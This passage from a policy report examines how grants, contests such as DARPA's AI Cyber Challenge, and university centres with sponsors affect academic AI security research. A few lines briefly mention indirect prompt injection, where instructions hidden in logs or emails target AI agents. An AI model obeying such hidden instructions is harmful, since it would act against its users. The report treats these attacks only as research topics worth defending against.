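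Ohio State named 11 researchers who would take part. Most were engineers, but the group also included specialists in law, medicine and public affairs. Taking part offered them influence and contact with other disciplines, but the university's announcement does not mention money. Academics had to contribute their time, and a promotion committee would probably count the work as service.

The contact may still have been worthwhile. Two researchers on the list, Zhiqiang Lin and Huan Sun, later co-wrote the Alice-and-Bob paper on the difference between safety and security, and the consortium needed such definitions for its guidelines. But Lin and Sun worked at the same university and could easily have written the paper without the consortium.

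President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed AI safety or fairness among the skills NIST wanted and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academics who had joined to work on the original tasks saw their purpose change in little more than a year, less time than many take to finish a large study.

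### The National Academies meeting

American officials have also asked researchers to help decide what the field should study. At NSF's request, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a meeting in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026 to identify research priorities for securing AI. According to the programme, *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026), the meeting would inform future research by universities, companies and government. The opening speakers included Ellen Zegura, a Georgia Tech professor on loan to NSF, where she is responsible for AI funding strategy. The meeting therefore gave academics a chance to influence the people who write calls for proposals.

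The first panel had to define AI security and distinguish it from AI safety and ordinary cybersecurity. Later sessions covered threat models, how far established security principles apply to AI, and how to measure whether a system is secure. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois gave a short talk called "Why we need to shorten research cycles". Shorter cycles matter because a study planned around one company's model may appear only after the company has replaced it.

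Seven of the 18 panellists held university posts. Every panel included at least one of them except the panel on AI agents, whose speakers came from NIST, Microsoft, an identity consultancy and an industry association. Companies operate most of the agents that attackers are trying to hijack, so they may well also have most of the experience, though one meeting cannot show who leads a field.

A list of priorities can make practical work more respectable, and NSF could use it to target funding. But the list itself provides no money, and NSF was already making far fewer new grants.

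### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A competition pays for a result instead of a proposal. Kathleen Fisher, another speaker at the National Academies, directed the DARPA office that ran the AI Cyber Challenge between 2023 and 2025. Teams had to build programs that use AI to find and repair flaws in other software. The contest was mainly about using AI for security rather than protecting AI systems, but it tested whether a government could persuade academics to build practical defences.

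DARPA gave the teams' systems widely used open-source programs, written in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Once a round had started, no human could help. To prove a flaw was real, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. It could earn more points with a patch that removed the flaw and left the rest of the program working. Quick and accurate submissions scored higher, so a system that submitted many guesses would lose points.

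The prizes came to $29.5 million:

| Stage | Who received money | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up awards | 7 small companies | $1 million | $7 million |
| Semi-final, August 2024 | 7 teams | $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025: first place | Team Atlanta | $4 million | $4 million |
| Final: second place | Trail of Bits | $3 million | $3 million |
| Final: third place | Theori | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

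University groups led four of the seven teams in the final, including Team Atlanta, in which Georgia Tech worked with Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. The other three university-led teams came from Texas A&M, from Northwestern and its partners, and from Shellphish, an alliance of Arizona State, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue. Security companies took second and third place.

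In the final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so other researchers and companies could use them.

The competition removed several obstacles that discourage defence research. Teams scored more for patching a vulnerability than for only finding one, and they did not have to convince reviewers that their methods were novel. The organisers supplied realistic software and a common test, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave finalists credit to use their models. A university team could win millions of dollars for engineering that a conference might not have accepted.

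The financial risk was high, however. About 40 teams entered the semi-final. If they had all been equally good, each would have had a 17.5 percent chance of reaching the final. The expected winnings from both stages would have been:

($14 million + $8.5 million) / 40 ≈ $560,000

A team that spent half a million dollars on its entry would have made a small profit on average, but more than four in five teams would have won nothing. The start-up awards protected seven small companies from this risk. University teams had to fund their early work from other sources, which favours large groups that have other grants or a partner such as Samsung.

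Academics did publish work from the contest. In the month after the final, Team Atlanta published a long technical report on its winning system, Atlantis, and the Texas A&M team wrote a paper on its own system. Promotion committees can also easily understand a victory, and the CRA's advice on judging impact would support giving credit for software that others use. Teams that lost early had less to show, although they could still write about any new technique they had developed.

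An earlier DARPA contest suggests that competitions can also help academic careers. Giovanni Vigna, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, founded the team Shellphish, which the National Academies credit with more appearances in DEF CON's hacking finals than any other. In 2016 it came third in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a similar contest from before the era of language models. Its members published research on the tools they had built, some of it at NDSS, and two of them, Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang, became professors at Arizona State about two years later. Students that good might have been hired anyway, but their work for the contest also produced the kind of papers that hiring committees look for.

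## University centres with industry and government partners

A university centre brings together professors from departments such as computer science and law, and raises money for their joint work. Companies and government bodies may pay for the research, suggest problems or supply data. Academics at most centres can publish openly, unlike researchers in a classified laboratory, though some contracts let a sponsor read a paper before publication.

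### How a centre fits into a university

A centre's director is normally a professor who also holds a departmental post. Most other members are affiliates who keep their own jobs and join for particular projects. A centre can usually hire research staff and pay doctoral students, but professors belong to departments, which usually decide whom to promote. A junior professor who spends half the week working for a centre can therefore still need the votes of colleagues who aren't involved in it to be promoted.

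The form of payment largely determines how much say a sponsor gets:

| Form of payment | Who usually chooses the research | Usual terms on results |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | The university, within the purpose the donor named | The university keeps the rights, and the donor does not review papers |
| Membership fee | A board on which the members vote | Members see results early and share a licence |
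| Sponsored project | The company and the professor | The contract decides, and may give the company special rights |

A company can support a professor's work at Carnegie Mellon University with an unrestricted gift, or it can sponsor a project, choosing the topic and deliverables and paying for about nine months of research. Nine months is long enough to develop many attacks, but it may be too short for a defence that the team has to keep retesting.

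Some university centres pool membership fees from many companies. NSF has a standard model for such centres, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI (ISEAI) at George Mason University follows it while waiting for official status. According to ISEAI's *Membership Information*, an organisation pays $25,000 a year for half a vote on the advisory board, $50,000 for one vote or $100,000 for two. The centre spends 90 percent of the fees directly on research and 10 percent on overheads.

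The board's votes determine where money goes. Board members in NSF's centres help to select and evaluate projects, according to NC State's *Industry*. Under rules NSF issued in 2017, universities in a joint centre divide the fees based on which projects the board has chosen.

Suppose a centre has two members paying $100,000, eight paying $50,000 and four paying $25,000. It collects $700,000 and spends $630,000 directly on research. A $50,000 member has one of the 14 votes and access to research that cost more than twelve times its fee. Pooling fees eases the public-good problem, but a company that stays out can still read the published papers, so centres reserve some benefits for members, such as early results and contact with students they might hire.

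Ownership terms vary, but NSF's *Membership Agreement* always includes collective decisions, access to results before publication, and a review of papers. Under an older NSF contract, the *Sample Agreement Form*, for example, the university owned any patents, and members who helped pay for the application received a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence. A company could ask the university to delay a paper if it gave its reasons in writing within 60 days of the university's posting the text. Companies often want such a delay to allow time for a patent application, because in many countries an inventor who publishes before applying loses the right to a patent.

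A sponsor's review can delay defence papers more than attack papers. Researchers who find a flaw in a product often keep the details confidential for up to 90 days while they wait for a fix, so the review can take place during that time. A student with a new defence has no such reason to wait, and the review might make them miss a conference deadline.

Some universities offer companies more control. An institute described in Northeastern University's *Partnerships* advertises "fast-track, proprietary research agreements" and gives sponsors priority in seeing its intellectual property. If such an agreement keeps results secret, a doctoral student may be unable to include them in a thesis.

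### The ACTION institute

Public money can support a centre without annual fees. In 2023 NSF funded the Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), one of seven new national AI research institutes. According to Purdue University's *NSF funds institute to research AI-powered cybersecurity*, the grant was $20 million over five years. The institute has members at 11 universities. Its leader is Giovanni Vigna of UC Santa Barbara, who founded Shellphish.

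ACTION's researchers planned to build AI agents that would assess threats and weaknesses, detect attacks, work out who is responsible, and help the victim respond and recover. At the launch, they described an imaginary city that runs its water and power through one automated system. Criminals plant a subtle flaw in the software and spread through the system by actions that look like glitches, until they can shut everything down. A detector trained on known threats might miss each small step, but an agent that could reason about the steps together might recognise the attack.

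Most of this work uses AI for security, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and it counts as AI security mainly when the attackers use AI too. But the agents also need protection, because an attacker who knows that an agent reads a network's activity logs can try to hide instructions in them, which is another form of indirect prompt injection.

If the 11 universities split the grant equally, each would get about $364,000 a year, slightly more than the largest award from NSF's security programme provides. Purdue University named six professors who would take part. If they divided an equal share among themselves, each would have about $61,000 a year, perhaps enough for one doctoral student. Purdue may receive more than an equal share because it is one of the institute's main hubs.

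ACTION's five years of funding can support a student through most of a doctorate, which makes a slow defence project less risky. The institute also introduces academics to specialists elsewhere who understand their work. This could help a junior professor whose department has few security researchers, but universities often want tenure letters from people who have not worked closely with the candidate. ACTION does not change the department's tenure standards, and its funding ends before anyone hired at its launch would complete the six-year trial period.

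ACTION's effect on research is hard to separate from what its members would have done anyway. The Shellphish team comes from three universities, two of which belong to the institute. It reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, but it had come third in a similar contest seven years before ACTION existed.

### Carnegie Mellon's CyLab and its incident response team

CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, dates from 2003 and relies much more on companies. According to Aryaka, a networking company that sponsors it, CyLab has more than 100 core and affiliated faculty and 100 graduate students. Sponsors can support CyLab as a whole or join an initiative on a particular subject.

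CyLab also gives small grants to researchers on its own campus. In 2022 it awarded over $400,000 to 18 people in seven departments, an average of about $22,000 each. It judged projects on originality, intellectual merit, likely impact and fit with its own priorities. A grant of this size can fund the early results a professor needs to apply for a larger one, though it will not pay for a doctorate. It is also a cheap way to interest researchers from other departments in security.

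In September 2026 Amazon became a founding sponsor of CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Initiative, which studies AI systems that attack and defend computer networks. Its plans include the Cyber Autonomy Arena, a test environment where complete attack and defence systems will compete under realistic conditions. According to CyLab (2026), anyone from a university or company will be able to contribute attacks, defences, models and data, and researchers can then compare what works and why.

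The Arena could make defences easier to publish, because a common set of strong attacks would give authors and sceptical reviewers a test they both accept. But people will have to keep adding new attacks, or researchers may tune their defences to the Arena, as they did to the benchmark for adversarial examples.

Amazon has direct contact with CyLab's researchers, can comment on the direction of research, and takes part in technical advisory activities. In return, it helps fund software that CyLab expects to make open source. The terms seem to have become more open since CyLab's early days, when, according to eWeek's *Carnegie Mellon Lab Tackles Cyber-Security*, the companies that paid the most were to receive rights to its inventions. But this is only one initiative, and other CyLab sponsors may have different contracts.

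Companies will also be able to adapt the Arena's components for private use. A bank, for example, could test a defence on its own network traffic without showing the traffic to students. Academics would then learn only what the bank chose to tell them, even if the bank were a sponsor.

Another possible source of evidence about real attacks is the AI security incident response team that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute formed in 2023. People can report attacks on AI systems, or weaknesses in them, to the team. Lucariello wrote in *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* that it would do research as well as respond to reports, drawing on experts across the university. The institute has run a coordination centre for ordinary software flaws since 1988, so it already had experience dealing with companies and the people who find faults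 in their products.

Such reports could have helped show whether criminals used adversarial examples, because a response team can examine the affected system soon after an attack. The reports would still leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and victims may insist on confidentiality, which limits what a student can publish.

The team also employs people specifically to fix problems. A member who spends a month helping a hospital repair its chatbot has done their job, even if the flaw was well known. However, the team does not change how academic departments would judge a professor for the same work.

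Carnegie Mellon's partnerships mainly change the supply of money, students and test systems. Amazon also pays for doctoral fellowships through a separate hub that opened at the university in October 2025, though the hub covers robotics and other branches of AI as well as security.

### Pennsylvania's Schlein Center

The University of Pennsylvania's Schlein Center for Cybersecurity depends on a $5 million pledge made in 2021 by Ted Schlein, a venture capitalist who invests in security companies. According to Schlein Center for Cybersecurity's *Our Founder*, he is a trustee of the university and a member of its engineering school's board of overseers. Newsroom America's *Penn Launches Schlein Center for Cybersecurity to Tackle AI-Fueled Threats* (2026) reported that the centre launched that October, five years after the pledge.

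The University of Pennsylvania's *Data with Due Diligence*, which announced the pledge, discussed trustworthy data, privacy and "fake news", and mentioned AI mostly as a tool for assessing risk. By 2026 the university was presenting the centre as a response to threats driven by AI, but the centre's research has changed less than that suggests. The Schlein Center for Cybersecurity's *Our Mission* lists cryptography, secure hardware, programming languages and mathematical proofs about software, and describes the security of machine learning as an area into which the centre is "expanding".

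These older subjects could still be useful for AI security. Nobody can prove that a language model will ignore every hidden instruction, but researchers may be able to prove properties of the ordinary software around it. For example, they could design an email agent so that it cannot send a file to any address the user has not approved, whatever the model outputs. A specialist in programming languages might think of this sooner than someone who trains models.

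The Schlein Center for Cybersecurity most clearly helps researchers by giving them colleagues from other fields. Its listed affiliates include law professors, a specialist in cyber conflict and the university's chief information security officer, who has to protect a large organisation every day and can tell researchers which defences are too awkward to run. A lawyer who studies insurance could help work out who should pay when an AI agent leaks a customer's files.

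Such a project could be hard to place in a leading conference, for the same reasons as other work between fields. Affiliates also depend on their own departments or schools for promotion. Michael Hicks, the director, is a professor and associate chair in the computer science department, according to the Schlein Center for Cybersecurity. He is well placed to explain security research to colleagues there, but the law school decides whether to promote a law professor. At least one affiliate is an assistant professor, and most American academics at that rank do not yet have tenure.

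If the university spends the $5 million evenly over ten years, it has $500,000 a year. If it invests the whole sum and spends 4.5 percent annually, it has $225,000 a year indefinitely, which might support two or three students. Either would be steadier than a four-year grant, but not enough to pay for research by all the affiliates.

### New York's plan to test frontier models

New York's centre has much more money and a more political task. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on 10 November 2026 at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). It will test frontier models and train specialists in AI safety (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Hochul said that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word".

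Donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave the centre $30 million. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) announced another $25 million in capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. None of the funders named at the launch develops frontier models, so the centre can criticise frontier model developers without losing its main income.

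More than 80 scientists will take part from their own institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, work at Cornell Tech and Columbia. Split equally among 80 people over ten years, the donors' $30 million would give each person $37,500 a year, less than a typical doctoral student costs. The participating scientists may therefore gain more from computing time and new contacts than from cash.

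The centre can do more for people who do not yet have a university job. It will recruit faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to work on its mission, according to Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*. A candidate in AI security would not have to compete with specialists in every other branch of computing. Such posts change whom a university hires, though a new professor would probably still need a department's approval for tenure.

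The centre will use computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership that serves universities across the state and whose board Secunda chairs. This should let researchers train many models on poisoned data or run thousands of tests on agents. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), quoting a Politico report, says Wing wants to study swarms of agents that act without human control and learn how to detect and prevent harm before it happens.

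More computers will not give the centre access to models that companies keep on their own servers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The governor's office hopes the centre's researchers will scrutinise the frameworks, which would give them new evidence about how companies say they protect their models.

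However, a framework is a company's own description of its precautions, and checking whether they work may require access to the model. The duties described at the launch do not include handing over unreleased models. Without a separate agreement, the centre would have to test models after release, through ordinary accounts or trusted access programmes. Even Britain's AI Security Institute temporarily lost early access in 2026, and a state university has less bargaining power.

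The centre also has to stay independent of the state. It will advise officials who want to regulate AI companies, and the governor has already presented it as a way to hold those companies accountable. A study showing that a company's safeguards worked well would be a good early sign that researchers could publish conclusions the governor did not expect.

Universities outside the West are setting up similar centres. The University of Hong Kong and the Global Cybersecurity Alliance announced theirs in December 2026, with the university's chair of cybersecurity as acting director. Hale (2026) reported in *Center for AI and Cybersecurity Research Launching* that it would study international standards and the security of language models, robots and connected devices. Like CyLab, it plans to release benchmarks and open-source tools. The centre is meant to give academics contact with security practitioners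 and partners abroad, but their university posts remain separate from it.

### How sponsors can affect research

Critics of industry funding worry that companies steer academics towards convenient topics, and that academics soften their criticism of companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for the health research organisation Cochrane, found that drug and device studies with company sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can affect a result in ways those checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

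Sponsors also influence which questions researchers ask. In 2018, Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this influence, mostly about health, and found that companies tended to favour research on products and activities they could sell. This probably applies better to AI security than the finding about favourable results, because many security papers do not evaluate a sponsor's product.

Evidence from security centres is thinner and is mainly what sponsors say about themselves. Cisco said it joined CyLab because talented teams there were working "in areas of strategic interest to Cisco", and it hoped the research would inform products for its customers. This does not show that Cisco changed any researcher's mind, but a company can alter a field without doing so, because the groups it supports can hire more students and publish more papers than those it passes over.

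Academics could become more cautious for fear of losing money, even if no sponsor complains. If a centre with ISEAI's fees lost one member paying $100,000 a year, it would have $90,000 less to spend on research each year, about the cost of a doctoral student at many universities. A director might quietly discourage a study that would embarrass that member. This would weaken the freedom to publish flaws, one of the main attractions of university research.

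Company sponsorship may do less harm to research on outside attackers than to other work on AI. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to want better defences against prompt injection, but less reason to support a study of whether its safety claims are true or whether a simpler product would serve customers better. Company sponsorship could therefore increase AI security research but leave some of the questions that matter most to buyers unanswered.

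One way centres limit a sponsor's power is by having members vote on projects, so that no single company chooses them all. In the 14-vote example, even the largest members have only two votes each. Voting works best when members have different interests. A bank that buys AI systems may want to know about flaws that the seller would rather not discuss, but a board made up only of sellers could reject a study of those flaws without any one of them having to object in public.

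Time limits on publication reviews prevent a company from blocking a paper by not replying, if the contract also limits the length of any delay the company requests. University ownership and non-exclusive licences make it harder for a sponsor to fund a defence and keep it from rivals. Unrestricted gifts let academics choose their projects, though a professor who hopes for another gift may still consider what the donor would like.

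Personal ties are harder to regulate. Hicks used to be a senior scientist at Amazon Web Services and is now an Amazon Scholar, according to the Schlein Center for Cybersecurity's *Our Director*. That experience helps him understand how large systems work in practice, which many academics do not. His ties to Amazon could also create a conflict of interest if the centre evaluated the company's products. The centre discloses the connection on its website, which lets readers take it into account but does not remove the conflict.

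Public money can pay for studies that sponsors would vote down, but governments have preferences too. NSF, for example, withdrew its support for research on misinformation. A centre with several kinds of funder depends less on any one of them. Open methods provide a further check, because other researchers can repeat the work. If CyLab releases the Arena's software as planned, outsiders could rerun a contest that included an Amazon product and check the result.

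## Whether institutes and targeted money change what academics study

Supporters of institutes and targeted grants want academics to do research they would not otherwise have done. A list of funded papers can't show that this has happened, because some might have appeared anyway. Testing it requires comparing what academics studied with what they would have studied without the money, and nobody can observe the latter directly.

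Suppose an institute pays for 20 papers on AI security. The authors would have written eight of them anyway, with money from elsewhere. Another four continue old projects under new labels, such as a study of faults in computer networks whose abstract now mentions AI agents. The last eight are new, but to write them the authors gave up three other papers on AI security. The institute has added five papers to the field:

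20 − 8 − 4 − 3 = 5

Relabelling, where a researcher rewrites the introduction but keeps doing the same work, is hard to spot from titles and abstracts. It is easier to detect by comparing the methods, data and threat models in the researcher's papers from before and after the grant. For example, someone who used to alter pixels to fool image classifiers and now hides instructions in emails to manipulate AI agents has changed topic.

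Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor LASR seems to have published an evaluation comparing the academics it supported with similar ones it did not, and better evidence comes from other sciences.

### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists propose their own topics for many NIH grants, but the agency also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. Each call he studied set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million.

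The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* explains the method. Software compared each call with each scientist's earlier publications. It gave most weight to topics that came up often in a document but rarely in the literature as a whole. If *w*ⱼ(*a*) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*, the similarity of two documents is:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁(*a*)*w*₁(*b*) + *w*₂(*a*)*w*₂(*b*) + … + *w*ₙ(*a*)*w*ₙ(*b*)

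Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls, which produced more than 20 million pairs, and looked at who applied for what. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity *s*, the money on offer *p* and the number of rivals *r* that a scientist would expect:

chance of applying = *F*(*s*) + *G*(*p*) + *δr* + other factors

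A generous funding call attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing to each applicant. Scientists must decide whether to apply before they know who else will, so Myers predicted the number of rivals partly from how close other scientists' work was to the topic. Myers then compared the effect of money with the effect of a topic's similarity to a scientist's own work, to work out how much extra money makes up for a less familiar subject.

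Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which quotes an earlier draft of the study, puts this at an extra $1 million a year. The shift is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a 30 percent change in a scientist's work would take about $4 million, much more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

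Familiarity with the topic influenced who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners published. NIH's reviewers grade proposals by scientific field, but separate institutes for cancer, mental health and other areas fund them, so one of two equally good proposals can lose because its institute has less money. This let Myers compare winners with similar losers. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be good value, because Myers found signs that they attract more productive scientists.

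His dollar figures probably overstate the cost of moving someone into AI security. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000, whereas a researcher who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots can keep the same computers. NIH also uses its calls partly to fund neglected topics, while research on language models was already popular when Britain began offering its grants.

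The finding about who applies is more likely to hold in computing. A call for work on prompt injection will mostly attract people who already study attacks on models. That may be enough if the funder wants them to move from altering pixels in images to studying more realistic threats. But it will not bring in many criminologists, and the £200,000 maximum grant from Britain's Challenge Fund looks small for attracting them.

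Doctoral students have little earlier work to leave behind, so studentships like LASR's may change a field more cheaply than grants that tempt professors to switch. Funders could also pay established researchers to learn a new subject. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change focus, since funders almost always expect new results and papers.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academics how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure, who have the most to lose. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Although the study measured intentions rather than behaviour, it suggests that five years of funding would not by itself persuade an assistant professor to attempt a security defence that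 might fail.

### What joining a centre changes

Centres tend to have productive members partly because they choose productive people. *Superstars in the making?* (Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues, 2018) studied Stanford University from 1993 to 2014 and found that its interdisciplinary centres did select such people, but also made them more active. Its measures of activity included publications, grants, inventions and the number of students taught. *Influencing scientists' collaboration and productivity patterns through new institutions* (Ponomariov and Boardman, 2010) followed researchers at one large, well-established centre and found that membership increased their output and their collaboration with people in other disciplines, institutions and sectors.

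Professors who take part in an institute can gain new co-authors without much change in what they study. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns*, a case study of a US institute for mathematics and biology, found a significant increase in collaboration but only a moderate increase in publishing in new fields.

The French programme Laboratoires d'Excellence allows a fairer comparison, because some of the research clusters it rejected had received grades similar to those of clusters it funded. Carayol and Henry compared these two groups in *Programme Laboratoires d'Excellence*. They found that funding completely reorganised who worked with whom and led members to write more papers together, but raised their productivity only slightly.

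Carayol, Henry and Lanoe (2020) found in *Stimulating Peer Effects?* that researchers on the edge of the subject, whose work the cluster's proposal had not cited, gained the most. They published more, wrote more with the cluster's central members, and moved their own research closer to its theme. This is good evidence that a centre can change what some academics study, although members may have written some of the new joint papers to show the funder that they were working together. If the same pattern holds in AI security, a centre like Pennsylvania's will affect its law professors more than its established security researchers.

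The change might hurt those law professors' careers. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (Hackett, Leahey and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,526 papers from two American centres for ecology and evolution with about 386,000 from journals in related fields and general science. The centres bring together groups of 6 to 20 scientists and practitioners several times over two or three years. Their papers covered a more diverse mix of topics than the others, but such papers tended to receive fewer citations. The comparison can't show that the centres caused the diversity, because group leaders deliberately chose people with different expertise. But if security research follows the same pattern, a junior academic who joins such a group could end up with more diverse papers but fewer citations, and so a weaker case for tenure.

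### How many AI safety papers had institutional backing

The three-conference count offers a rough check for AI. Its compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. A language model then checked each match. The figures for 2019 to 2025 in this table are approximate:

| | 2019 | 2019 to 2025 | 2026 |
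|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers examined | 9 | 1,350 | 954 |
| With a listed organisation or funder | 5 | 450 | 150 |
| Without one | 4 | 900 | 804 |
| Share with one | 56% | 33% | 16% |

Listed organisations and funders supported more papers in 2026 than in 2019, but the rest of the field grew much faster. Of the 945 extra papers, 800 had no listed backer. The share of papers with a listed backer in 2026 was half the average for 2019 to 2025. That average is a more reliable baseline than 2019 alone, when a single paper would have moved the share by 11 percentage points.

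Even if every paper with a listed backer existed only because of that backer, the growth would still be large. The 804 safety papers with no listed backer made up 6.7 percent of all papers accepted at the 2026 conferences, while all safety papers made up 1.5 percent in 2023.

Many of the backers were not cross-sector institutes. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, was the main organisation behind 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was behind 46, though the compilers say they credited it too generously. Google DeepMind was behind 42. Companies also contributed to many papers led by others. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5 percent of the total, and the next most common charitable funder in only 10.

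The count does not capture backing from any government institute that was not on the list, and the compilers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations with the organisations they did list. But the gaps would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the compilers had found only half of the backed papers from 2026, 654 of the 954 papers that year, or 69 percent, would still have had no backer.

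Informal influence is harder to account for. An academic can take a question from the AI Security Institute's problem book without acknowledging the institute in the paper. Conversely, an acknowledgement may refer to a small grant that made little difference. The figures also cover all safety research, and only about a third of that research concerns attackers, so the share of backed papers could be quite different for security alone.

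The main British grants probably did not cause the first surge, because they came too late. Safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the last of the 2024 papers were due in May 2024. The government announced LASR that November, and the AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. British money could have contributed more to the next doubling, by 2026, but there is no sign of this in the share of papers with listed backers, which fell. Open Philanthropy is more likely to have contributed to the early growth because it had funded safety research for years, though too few papers name it for its funding to explain most of the increase directly.

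### Papers written with companies

Institutes also hope that contact with companies will draw academics towards practical problems. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers published between 2010 and 2023 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Of these, 1,919, about 9 percent, had both company and academic authors. Academics were the first authors of roughly 80 percent of the joint papers in most years, which suggests they usually led the writing.

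Yamauchi and Katsurai then trained a language model to distinguish abstracts of joint papers from abstracts of papers with no company author. On a test with equal numbers of each, the model was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for random guessing. They concluded that companies' practical needs may not have much effect on the content of joint research.

Abstracts may not show all of that effect. A paper on a company's own spam filter might describe its method in much the same words as one that used public data, yet be far more useful to practitioners. Companies could also have influenced the whole field, so that purely academic papers resemble joint ones because both followed industry's lead. The study also covers all of AI, and eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are in China, so it is weak evidence about security centres in Britain or the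 United States.

The share of joint papers rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then declined until at least 2023. If these conferences are typical, safety research began growing rapidly while academics were writing a smaller share of their papers with companies.

### Other explanations for the growth

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the timing of the growth in research better than the founding of any institute does. It let researchers attack a system that millions of people used, whether or not they had an institute nearby. According to ETO's figures, safety research grew much faster in China than in the United States between 2019 and 2024. That difference is hard to attribute to British and American institutes, though China started from a lower base and has its own research funders.

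Cheap access to downloadable models such as Llama probably sped up the response. Access also explains some of the gaps in what academics studied. Research on attacks that work on a small open model grew quickly, while dangerous-capability evaluations, which often need the most powerful models, made up only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers.

Fashion could have led academics both to do more safety research and to relabel other work as safety research. Relabelling is unlikely to explain the growth of topics that barely existed in the early years, such as dangerous-capability evaluations and the monitoring of AI systems, but those two account for less than 5 percent of the safety papers. It is a more plausible explanation for older subjects such as interpretability, the largest topic in the count, because researchers could use the same methods as before and cite safety as their new motive.

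Student demand is the hardest cause to assess. Students who use chatbots every day may want to study them, and a supervisor who needs students may agree. If this were a major cause, many of the papers without listed backers should have first authors who had never published on another subject, which could be checked against their publication records.

None of these causes rules out a role for institutes. Chatbots probably helped lead governments to set up institutes and academics to change topic, so institutes and academic research on AI security could have grown together without one causing the other. Institutes could also have directed some of the new interest towards neglected problems. If an institute persuaded 20 people to work on defences for agents instead of another jailbreak, that would be useful but would not increase the total number of papers.

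### A study that could settle the question

A funder that scores its applicants could measure its own effect. Suppose it supports every proposal that scores at least 70 out of 100. Applicants with 69 and 71 are probably very similar, except that only one of them gets the money. If *Y* is the share of an applicant's later papers that deal with AI security, then:

effect of the grant ≈ average *Y* just above 70 − average *Y* just below 70

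People who do not know which applicants won should read the full papers and compare them with each applicant's earlier work, to guard against relabelling. They could also record whether each paper offers a defence and whether the authors tested it on a real system. The study should last at least six years, because the effect of NIH's targeted grants faded after four to five.

The main difficulty is the number of applicants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* by the usual statistical standard, a simple comparison needs about this many people on each side of the cut-off:

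*n* ≈ 15.7 × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *Y*. If *σ* is 30 percentage points and the grant raises *Y* by 10, the study needs about 141 people on each side. The Challenge Fund would pay for only 25 projects at its maximum grant, and perhaps ten of those would be close to the cut-off. With ten people on each side, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 38 points or more. Several funders would have to combine their records, and they would need more people than the formula gives, to allow for the remaining differences in score.

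Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, so the study should record their other grants. Others may pursue the idea without a grant because writing the proposal got them interested. Comparing funded and rejected applicants would not capture this effect of the call for proposals. Adding similar researchers who never applied would help, though they may have been less interested from the start. The results would also apply only to borderline proposals, and the best applicants might have found support anyway.

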